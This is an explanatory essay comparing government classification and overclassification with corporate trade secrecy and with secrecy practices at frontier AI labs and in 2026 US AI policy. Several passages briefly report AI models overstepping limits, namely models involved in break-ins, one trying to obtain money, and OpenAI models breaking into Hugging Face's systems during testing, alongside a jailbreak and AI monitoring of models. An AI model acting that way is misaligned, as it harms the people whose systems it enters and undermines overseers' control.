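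A company may not need an explicit promise. In 2002 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette ingredients. It found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their recipes secret. Hattingh fears that the AI laws will create a similar expectation by protecting every trade secret from the start, and so considers the exception more urgent than a procedure for challenging redactions. That is a good reason to write the exception early, but in practice the exception would depend on such a procedure, because otherwise each lab would decide what the public needs to know.

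None of these proposals would give a redaction an end date. SB 53 requires a lab to keep the unredacted information for five years, after which it may destroy the only copy. If a federal agency had written the same document and it had permanent historical value, the National Archives would preserve it, and the 25-year rule would eventually apply.

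## The costs of too much secrecy

Many government records that wait decades for release never needed protection. Overclassification means classifying information that does not meet the legal test, or classifying information at too high a level or for too long. A Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge, an assistant secretary, warned as early as 1956 that the problem was serious.

### Why officials overclassify

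An official may be punished for leaving a memo unclassified if it later helps an enemy, but is almost never punished for classifying a harmless one. The Coolidge committee observed that superiors might severely criticize a subordinate for releasing sensitive information but rarely for overprotecting it. *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (Goitein and Shapiro, 2011) notes that the 9/11 Commission found much the same imbalance almost fifty years later.

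Deciding that a document is harmless also takes more work than classifying it. Former officials in the defense secretary's office admitted that they had classified nearly everything they wrote before a decision, to be safe. Many classified computer systems suggest a default level that the writer can accept with a few clicks. Original classifiers must be able to describe the damage they expect, but the government's general rules do not require them to write it down.

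Derivative classification then copies these choices into new documents. The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, part of a 1997 study for Congress, found that 94 percent of classification actions over six years were derivative. About three million people could mark information as classified, and many did not know the proper procedures. An analyst who thinks a source document is overclassified can challenge its marking, but has to keep using that marking until the challenge is resolved.

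Some officials classify information to control who sees it. Former intelligence officers told *The Washington Post* that the CIA had raised the classification of some information to keep it from the National Counterterrorism Center's staff. Other officials carelessly classify more than they need to when protecting a real secret. One agency classified a memo about a visiting day for employees' families because the person who signed it worked under cover, when it could have just left out the name.

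### What the government counts

In fiscal 2016, agencies reported 39,240 original classification decisions and about 55.2 million derivative ones, according to an official announcement that Price (2017) reprinted in *National Archives*. The next year they reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones.

These counts are a poor guide to how much secrecy there is. Derivative decisions rose from nearly 6 million in 1996 to 95 million in fiscal 2012, largely because agencies had begun to count electronic records, according to POGO's *Executive Office Reports that Classification Is Declining*. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, has not published a government-wide count for any year since 2017. Its director, Mark Bradley, explained in the office's *2018 Report to the President* that it needed more uniform and accurate ways to collect the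 data.

The cost estimates have problems too. Moynihan (1997), in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, put the direct cost of secrecy in 1996 at $5.2 billion. The official estimate for fiscal 2010 was $10.17 billion, excluding the CIA, the NSA and some other intelligence agencies. Price (2018), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*, gave a figure of $18.39 billion for fiscal 2017.

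All three figures include the cost of protecting genuine secrets, and Goitein and Shapiro found no study of how much the government would save by classifying less. Some savings would be easy to get. A 1993 audit found that an ordinary filing cabinet cost the government about $174, while one for classified paper cost $2,160. But a classified computer network costs nearly as much to run even when it holds fewer files.

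In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office counted 1,661 officials who could make original classification decisions. It also examined a small sample of 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so this figure is not a rate of overclassification. Eight of the nine classification guides the office reviewed failed to meet at least one requirement. At one agency, none of the employees it interviewed used the agency's guide or knew that it existed.

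ISOO still collects cost figures but warns against relying on them. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the office could not tell whether the differences came from changes in spending or in accounting methods. The amount of secret material is probably still rising. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that the Pentagon introduced a new system in November 2026 to manage the growing volume.

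### How much is overclassified

Estimates range from a small minority of secrets to nearly all of them:

| Who made the estimate | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | The government could cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90 percent | The panel's judgment |
| Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan | Only 10 percent of classification protected legitimate secrets | Personal experience |
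| Senator John Kerry, 1993 | At most a couple of hundred pages out of thousands still mattered | Files on prisoners of war and missing soldiers |
| A senior Pentagon official under President George W. Bush | 50 percent is overclassified | Personal experience |
| Agencies, fiscal 2016 | They could release 85 percent of pages at least in part | 248,413 pages that requesters had asked them to review |
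| Agencies, fiscal 2017 | 8 percent of employees' challenges to a classification were right | Hundreds of challenges, mostly at a few agencies |

Goitein and Shapiro collected the first four estimates, and the Federation of American Scientists reported the last. The 85 percent figure is probably too high for secrets in general, because requesters choose what to ask for and a page may have deserved secrecy when it was new. The 8 percent figure may be too low, since agencies were judging their own decisions.

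A 2006 ISOO audit is better evidence. Agencies had removed thousands of records from the open shelves of the National Archives because they considered them still classified. ISOO checked 1,353 of these and found that 24 percent clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12 percent were doubtful. Agencies had picked out these records as sensitive, so the share of wrongly classified records may well be higher among ordinary classified files. The officials' estimate of half is therefore plausible, but 90 percent would need stronger evidence than personal experience.

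### The Moynihan Commission

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired the commission that Congress created to study government secrecy. In its unanimous 1997 report, the commission called secrecy a form of regulation. People cannot tell what a secrecy rule keeps from them, so they cannot object to it as they could to an ordinary regulation. The commission complained in its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* that, outside nuclear energy, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret."

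The commission also argued that less secrecy would protect important secrets better. When agencies mark harmless papers Secret, officials lose respect for the marking, and more people need clearances to do routine work. Few people can see warhead designs, and public leaks of them are rare, which fits this argument. But nobody has measured how much overclassification adds to leaks.

The commission proposed a law that would allow classification only for a demonstrable need. Officials would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure, and most secrets would expire after ten years unless an agency renewed them. Moynihan and Senator Jesse Helms introduced a bill in May 1997, but Congress never passed it. About 20 years later, a witness told Congress that the government had never carried out most of the commission's recommendations. The testimony was published on Unredacted, a blog about government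 secrecy.

### The 9/11 Commission and later reforms

In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reported that the CIA had failed to tell the FBI that one future hijacker had a US visa and another had entered the country. The commission blamed the need-to-know rule and warned that security requirements "nurture overclassification."

The hijackers' case is stronger evidence against compartmentalization than against overclassification. The CIA had good reason to keep the names of terrorism suspects secret, but it could have shared them with FBI agents who had clearances. Agencies did share more information after the attacks, but the wider sharing also gave Chelsea Manning access to the diplomatic cables.

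Reforms have had modest results. The number of officials who can make original classification decisions fell from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s to fewer than 5,400 in 1995, and has since fallen by more than two-thirds. But this did little to limit derivative classification. A 2010 law required agencies to improve training and inspectors general to check for overclassification. Agencies canceled 221 of 2,865 classification guides in a review that ended in 2017.

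The 9/11 Commission also wanted the government to publish its total intelligence budget, which the government began doing in 2007. In *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy*, Aftergood had hoped that publishing the budget would lead officials to rethink other inherited secrets, but there is little sign that it did. In September 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board was still asking for the release of the commission's own records, according to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026).

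Newer proposals try to change officials' incentives. Goitein and Shapiro want inspectors general to audit individual classifiers, and they want agencies to pay small rewards for successful challenges. The Knight First Amendment Institute would make agencies spend 10 percent as much on declassification as they spend on classification. Random audits seem the most promising, because people who overclassify would risk being caught and the results would show how common the problem is.

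Stricter rules on classification might push officials toward other labels. The Moynihan Commission found at least 52 markings on unclassified information. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed letting the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

### The plutonium injections

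Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the American nuclear program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The program wanted the results so it could better protect its workers. There is little evidence that the patients knew what they were receiving.

In an April 1947 memo, an Atomic Energy Commission official ordered staff not to release documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits, and to classify such work as Secret. The official still allowed them to release papers on the medical benefits of radioactive materials, so the order was evidently meant to protect the commission's reputation. According to a presidential advisory committee that investigated in 1995, another official, also in 1947, wanted to withhold papers on contaminated soil and water near nuclear sites and on dangers to employees,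 out of concern about insurance claims and the commission's prestige.

A congressional report described the injections in 1986 but did not name the patients. In 1993 Eileen Welsome, an Albuquerque newspaper reporter, identified several of them, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began opening the records. Elmer Allen, a railroad porter injected in 1947, had died in 1991.

### Why companies mark everything confidential

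Companies also have a reason to label too much. A missing or confusing label can help the defendant in a trade secret case, while an unnecessary label has almost no downside. Linwei Ding's lawyers hoped Google's labels would help his defense in this way. A broad NDA likewise saves a company from deciding which facts are valuable. The main legal risk of labeling everything is that a court may stop taking the labels seriously.

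A company bears much of the harm from its own secrecy. It cannot use a hidden result to attract customers, investors or researchers, so it often has a reason to publish. When an agency overclassifies, however, most of the harm falls on other agencies, taxpayers and the public. A company loses its incentive to disclose when the secret is a hazard, because secrecy then protects the company and harms other people.

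### DuPont and Theranos

DuPont had evidence that PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, was dangerous long before Wilbur Tennant's lawsuit exposed its files. In 1981 its supplier 3M reported that the chemical had apparently caused eye defects in unborn rats, and DuPont moved women out of jobs that exposed them to it. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water near its West Virginia plant. In 1991 it set an internal safety limit of one part per billion for drinking water and found about three times that level in a local supply, but did not tell residents.

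A later settlement funded an independent panel of scientists, who used data from about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012 the panel found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims, without admitting fault.

DuPont barely needed trade secret law to hide the hazard of PFOA. It could stay silent, because residents who had never heard of the chemical had no reason to ask about it.

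Theranos, a California blood-testing company, relied much more on secrecy agreements. It claimed it could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Employees and visitors had to sign NDAs, and the company cited trade secrecy as the reason outsiders could not examine its technology. But its own device performed only about a dozen kinds of test on patients' blood. Theranos ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

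Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw unreliable results and left in 2014. Shultz spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. The company's lawyers accused him of revealing trade secrets, and he later said his legal defense had cost his family more than $400,000. Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories.

The *Journal* published its first article on these problems in October 2015. Government inspectors then found conditions that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos withdrew or corrected tens of thousands of test results. In 2022 a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

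In both cases, someone had the legal power to override the company's secrecy. A court could order DuPont to hand over documents, and inspectors could enter Theranos's laboratory without signing an NDA. These cases cannot show how often companies hide hazards, because hazards that stay hidden are not documented.

### What secrecy protects

Quist defends classification as part of a government's duty to keep its people alive, because some information would give an enemy a serious advantage. The Moynihan Commission itself wanted strict protection for information that could help terrorists or expose an intelligence source. An official can declassify a document later but cannot take back a published weapon design, so some caution is reasonable even if many classified pages turn out to be harmless. This argument depends on someone reviewing the decision later, and the long declassification backlogs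 show that this often doesn't happen.

Secrecy can stop people from building on each other's work, as Gross found for wartime patents. But trade secrecy also protects investment, because a company that spends years improving a manufacturing process would earn less from it if competitors could copy it immediately. NDAs also let the company share the process with suppliers.

Confidentiality can also help people speak honestly about danger. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has received more than two million reports. Aviation regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly. NASA removes the reporter's identity and publishes the safety problem, which is a better model for safety information than keeping both secret.

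### Who pays for a mistake

| | State classification | Corporate trade secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if too much comes out | Soldiers, intelligence sources and the public | The company, its investors and employees; the public if the information is dangerous |
| Who suffers if too much stays hidden | Other agencies, taxpayers and the public | Competing researchers; customers, workers and neighbors if it hides a hazard |
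| Who can correct it from inside | The agency or the president; employees with access can challenge a marking | The company's managers |
| Who can correct it from outside | The appeals panel, judges and Congress | Judges and regulators |

Outsiders can also correct a company by finding out for themselves what it hides. A university chemist could have tested the water near DuPont's plant and published the result, and a doctor could compare Theranos's results with another laboratory's. These checks require access to the water or the patient, and outsiders have no such access to a weapon inside a military base. If they work out a flaw in a warhead's design from public sources, the born secret doctrine may forbid them to publish it.

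The classification system at least treats overclassification as a violation and makes ISOO responsible for looking for it. Trade secret law does not prohibit a company from marking a worthless document confidential, and usually nobody outside the company checks the label unless there is a lawsuit.

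## How frontier AI labs keep secrets

Most secrecy at frontier AI labs is company policy rather than a government requirement. The labs now withhold many details that they used to publish, and they have copied methods from classified programs, such as vetting staff and dividing projects into compartments.

### From open to closed publication

In 2017 researchers at Google published a full description of the transformer. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of its training text. Three years later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly.

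Outsiders cannot tell which of those reasons explains a particular omission. In February 2019, OpenAI gave safety as its reason for holding back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier model, saying it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. An agency might declassify a document on similar grounds, but OpenAI set its own test and could have kept the model secret forever.

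In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the lab "putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

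A six-month delay is far shorter than the default ten-year classification period for government documents. But like the lab's non-competes in London, it may cover much of the time in which a method is valuable. Scientists can also lose credit if a competitor publishes first. Gregory Breit's committee avoided this problem in 1940 by promising authors that their papers would keep their original dates when published.

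DeepMind also withheld research that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company may shelve a paper just because it is embarrassing, which is not a permitted reason for an official to classify a document.

Restricting publication may make it harder for labs to keep scientists. Fortune (2026), citing figures from Zeki, which analyzes data on technical talent, reported that Google DeepMind's losses of staff to competitors had worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left in the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Those companies also keep many secrets, so the publication rules are unlikely to be the main reason people left.

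### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured how much AI companies disclose. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 indicators, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The researchers ask companies for reports, then score the disclosures and let the companies respond.

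| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reported that scores fell from 2024 by 29 points for Meta, 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 5 for Anthropic. All four companies were in a middle group that averaged 36, far below IBM's 95.

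Part of the decline occurred because the researchers replaced the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had once made public, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers collected its public statements themselves.

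OpenAI and Google received no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

The index measures openness better than it measures responsible secrecy. A company can earn a point for revealing its energy use and lose one for withholding a training method that could help a competitor build a dangerous model.

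### Information tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI limits knowledge of sensitive projects to selected employees, a practice called information tenting. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only people "read in" to a project could discuss it or see its details. Intelligence agencies use the same phrase for giving someone access to a compartmented program. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the code name Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

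The Financial Times described these rules in July 2025, along with several physical and technical controls. OpenAI kept some systems offline and put fingerprint scanners on doors. It also blocked computers from the internet unless someone had approved the connection, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Completes Comprehensive Security Overhaul to Shield AI Models*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reported that OpenAI had tightened security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. But OpenAI was already using tents in 2024, when it developed o1.

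Some employees found the rules hard to work under. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. An engineer outside the tent could not help with even a small part of the project, while one inside might learn far more than the job required. A need-to-know rule is supposed to prevent both. OpenAI later refined its system.

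OpenAI's offices still had "tented spaces" in November 2026, as well as turnstiles, according to a newer Financial Times investigation summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab had a whole building that other staff could not enter, and even senior vice presidents needed approval to visit.

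OpenAI compartmentalized its code less than its offices. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Most of the code was in one large repository. Its complexity may once have protected it from intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main one did not contain model weights.

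An internal AI assistant can weaken compartments in a similar way, because it finds documents that an employee would not know to look for. According to a court filing, the engineer charged with hiding a recorder in OpenAI's conference room had used such a tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In August 2026 OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, one person told Reuters.

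### Controls at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has described its controls in more detail. In October 2024 it published a nonbinding plan for stronger security, much of which it said was already in place. The plan included "multiple clearance levels" for staff and compartments for assets such as training techniques. No employee would have permanent, unrestricted access to model weights. Someone who needed them would give a reason, get a colleague's approval and receive temporary access. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices.

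By May 2025 Anthropic had introduced two-party authorization and limits on how much data could leave its systems at once. If a company capped outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days instead of about two hours, giving security staff time to notice.

Anthropic designed these measures to stop criminals and other attackers without government backing. That month it also amended the definition of its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders under a state's control. A classified program has to plan for such people because of cases like Klaus Fuchs, a sophisticated insider under Soviet control.

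In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype environments to learn how much an air gap (complete separation from outside networks) would slow its work. It had put little effort into the corresponding physical security. In May it had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

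Anthropic also wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027. It would keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by employees, intruders or AI models. A system like that might have caught Linwei Ding at Google much sooner.

Anthropic is much less strict about the roadmap itself. It redacts the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, but every full-time employee can read the full text. A weapons program would not tell its whole staff about gaps in its defenses. Anthropic's approach makes a leak more likely, but it also lets employees notice when the company misses a goal.

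Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels as targets and recommends stronger protection for more dangerous models. It does not specify which employees may open which files. Evidence about everyday practice at Google comes mostly from Ding's trial, where his lawyers stressed how many people could open the files.

### Models used only inside the company

Labs use their newest models internally before the public hears about them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The paper adds that rules written for public releases may miss risks that arise during this period.

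Labs may never release some models. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models and that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that Anthropic might be keeping the model internal because it is too specialized for customers, is too dangerous to release, or could help other developers catch up.

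By November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to reserve all future frontier models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

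That reply is right, because an internal model is already in use. A lab's staff may rely on a secret model every day to write code and run experiments, whereas a secret bomb can sit in a bunker. Labs may even use fewer precautions internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning had found that companies often did not apply safeguards to models their own staff used.

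The closest government equivalent to a secret AI model is a special access program whose existence officials do not admit. The Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth attack plane in 1981 and acknowledged it only in 1988. Some members of Congress knew about the plane because Congress had to pay for it. A lab needs no legislator's approval to build a secret model, and it can reveal what the model can do without releasing it.

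### Restricted releases

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave access to only a small group of organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco. The company warned that attackers might use the model to break into software. Under Project Glasswing, these organizations could first look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

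Anthropic gave its partners access to the model much as an agency shares secrets with cleared contractors for a particular job. But Anthropic kept the weights and let the partners use the model through its own systems, so it could cut off anyone who misused it. That control was useful when outsiders reached the model through a contractor's access on the first day.

Anthropic also decided who would join Glasswing. A small software company outside the group could have equally serious flaws in its code but could not use the same model to search for them. Voters and Congress can object when the government chooses who receives a warning, but a company left out of Glasswing could only ask Anthropic to reconsider.

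### What the labs disclose

The labs still publish a good deal about risk. A system card describes a new model's abilities, test results and safeguards. A safety framework sets out what a company will do if its models become more dangerous, and a risk report estimates how much danger they pose. SB 53 now requires some of this disclosure, but Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before any law required it.

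These documents have included embarrassing findings:

- In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought they posed little danger with that model but would be unacceptable with more capable ones.
- The August 2026 risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' traffic for 11 months. Constantin counted 133 million chats.
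- Anthropic had deliberately turned off its models' cybersecurity safeguards before the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026, and a mistake in an outside company's setup connected the models to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These examples show that private labs sometimes publish bad news about themselves, and that they can disclose a failure within months, whereas the Goldsboro assessment took decades to become public. But the examples cannot show how many failures a lab keeps to itself, and most of them come from one company.

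A lab also controls how much it explains about an incident. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about the break-ins and considered its answer incomplete. In a follow-up letter, his office asked which models and dates the company's search had covered and how one model had tried to obtain money. It also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents, although there were in fact four.

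Anthropic sets its own test for what to redact from its risk reports. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, it withholds text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text if the public benefit does not justify disclosure. In principle this is better than the classification system, because the government never adopted the similar test that the Moynihan Commission proposed. Anthropic also let METR read the full report, and METR (2026) assessed whether the redactions and the stated reasons for them were justified.

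But Anthropic is a poor judge of the public benefit when the text concerns its own failures. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic redacted even the title of one appendix, which the contents page lists only as "[Appendix redacted]".

### Where the likeness to classification fails

| Practice at AI labs | Closest practice in a classified program | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publication limits | Classifying research | The lab needs no legal grounds and offers no outside appeal |
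| Information tenting | Compartments and need-to-know | The lab can open or close a tent whenever it likes |
| Staff vetting | Security clearances | The employer investigates and decides |
| Internal models | Unacknowledged special access programs | No legislature has to approve the spending |
| Restricted releases | Sharing secrets with cleared contractors | The company chooses its partners |
| Redacted risk reports | Redacted official reports | The company writes most of the rules on redaction |

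A lab has much less information than the government does about the people it chooses to trust. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that people had applied for jobs under false identities. Federal investigators can check applicants against intelligence files, and agencies such as the CIA give them lie detector tests, which federal law bars most private employers from using. The government also normally limits security clearances to US citizens. AI labs recruit researchers from around the world, and a citizenship rule would exclude many of the best.

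Labs can also rewrite their rules quickly. Anthropic issued eight versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in 2026. Some changes were minor, and the company publishes a record of its changes. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain material changes publicly, but not to get anyone's permission. A president can also replace the executive order on classification, but the head of a weapons laboratory cannot loosen it when a project is behind schedule.

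Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." Weapons programs also face deadlines, but they don't have to sell their most sensitive technology to millions of people. An AI lab earns money by letting customers around the world query its models, which also exposes the models to distillation. The lab can protect the weights and training methods by restricting staff access and securing its buildings, but it has to give customers access to some of what the model has learned.

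## Government secrecy over AI models and findings

In June 2026 the US government began imposing secrecy on top of the labs' own rules. It classified the tests it uses to judge AI models, restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, and asked labs to hold back a product and pause a line of research. It has not publicly stated a legal basis for some of these steps.

### The June 2 executive order

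President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for examining the most capable models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models." A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," and works with officials to choose those partners.

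Officials can classify the tests under Executive Order 13526 because the government produces them. But the June order cites no statute that would let officials require companies to submit their models, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. An article in Just Security argued that courts would immediately block a permit system without plausible statutory backing.

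The threshold for a covered model is also classified, so a developer cannot check for itself whether its model qualifies. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that some of this secrecy may be unavoidable, because detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their systems. But the secrecy makes it hard for smaller developers and researchers to tell whether officials apply the rules consistently. The government could publish the threshold in general terms and classify only the test questions. The Drell panel did something similar in 1990, when it published numerical safety limits for warheads without revealing the warheads' designs.

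### The June 12 letter

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive that barred foreign nationals from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unless Anthropic obtained a license. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

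Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive did not explain the national security concern in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said the technique had found a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other companies' models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the warning had apparently come from Amazon. It called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold for making it.

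The directive took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export license. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies that sell to China, and it does not publish them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

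- A 2018 export control law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A regulation lets it require a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither fits easily. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that letting a customer use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also pointed out that a model's future answers do not exist yet, and that the department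 has said potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On June 26 the department exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the ban on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The withdrawal left the customer with little to gain from the suit, so a court may never rule on whether the department had the power to impose the controls.

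### The request to OpenAI

Also on June 26, OpenAI announced that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said it was acting at the government's request and called the limited release a "short-term step" while officials finished the framework. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the decision as a response to pressure from the administration and noted that news of the decision had already leaked.

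Neither side publicly cited a law requiring the limited release. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing would be risky.

### The undisclosed framework

On August 3 the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not disclose its contents. An official told Axios that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. In September Axios reported that the participants were essentially relying on memory.

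The public knows the framework's contents from anonymous sources, who told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the government's review, a model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited employee access. The sources also said the framework had no process for publicly reporting harm that a model causes before its release. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing.

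The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argued for the group that the administration had created a regulatory process with no legal authority. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). These included the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31, and a draft executive order that the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority, so the public cannot read the government's account of its legal basis. This matters mainly if officials pressure companies to take part, because a truly voluntary program needs little legal authority.

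The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which covers only properly classified information. Its use of that exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify a record after someone requests it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. The refusal letter also warned of "grave damage" to national security, a phrase that matches none of the order's classification levels. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

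Most of the withheld records were messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. The earliest was from June 25, so officials were already clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework.

### The cryptography findings

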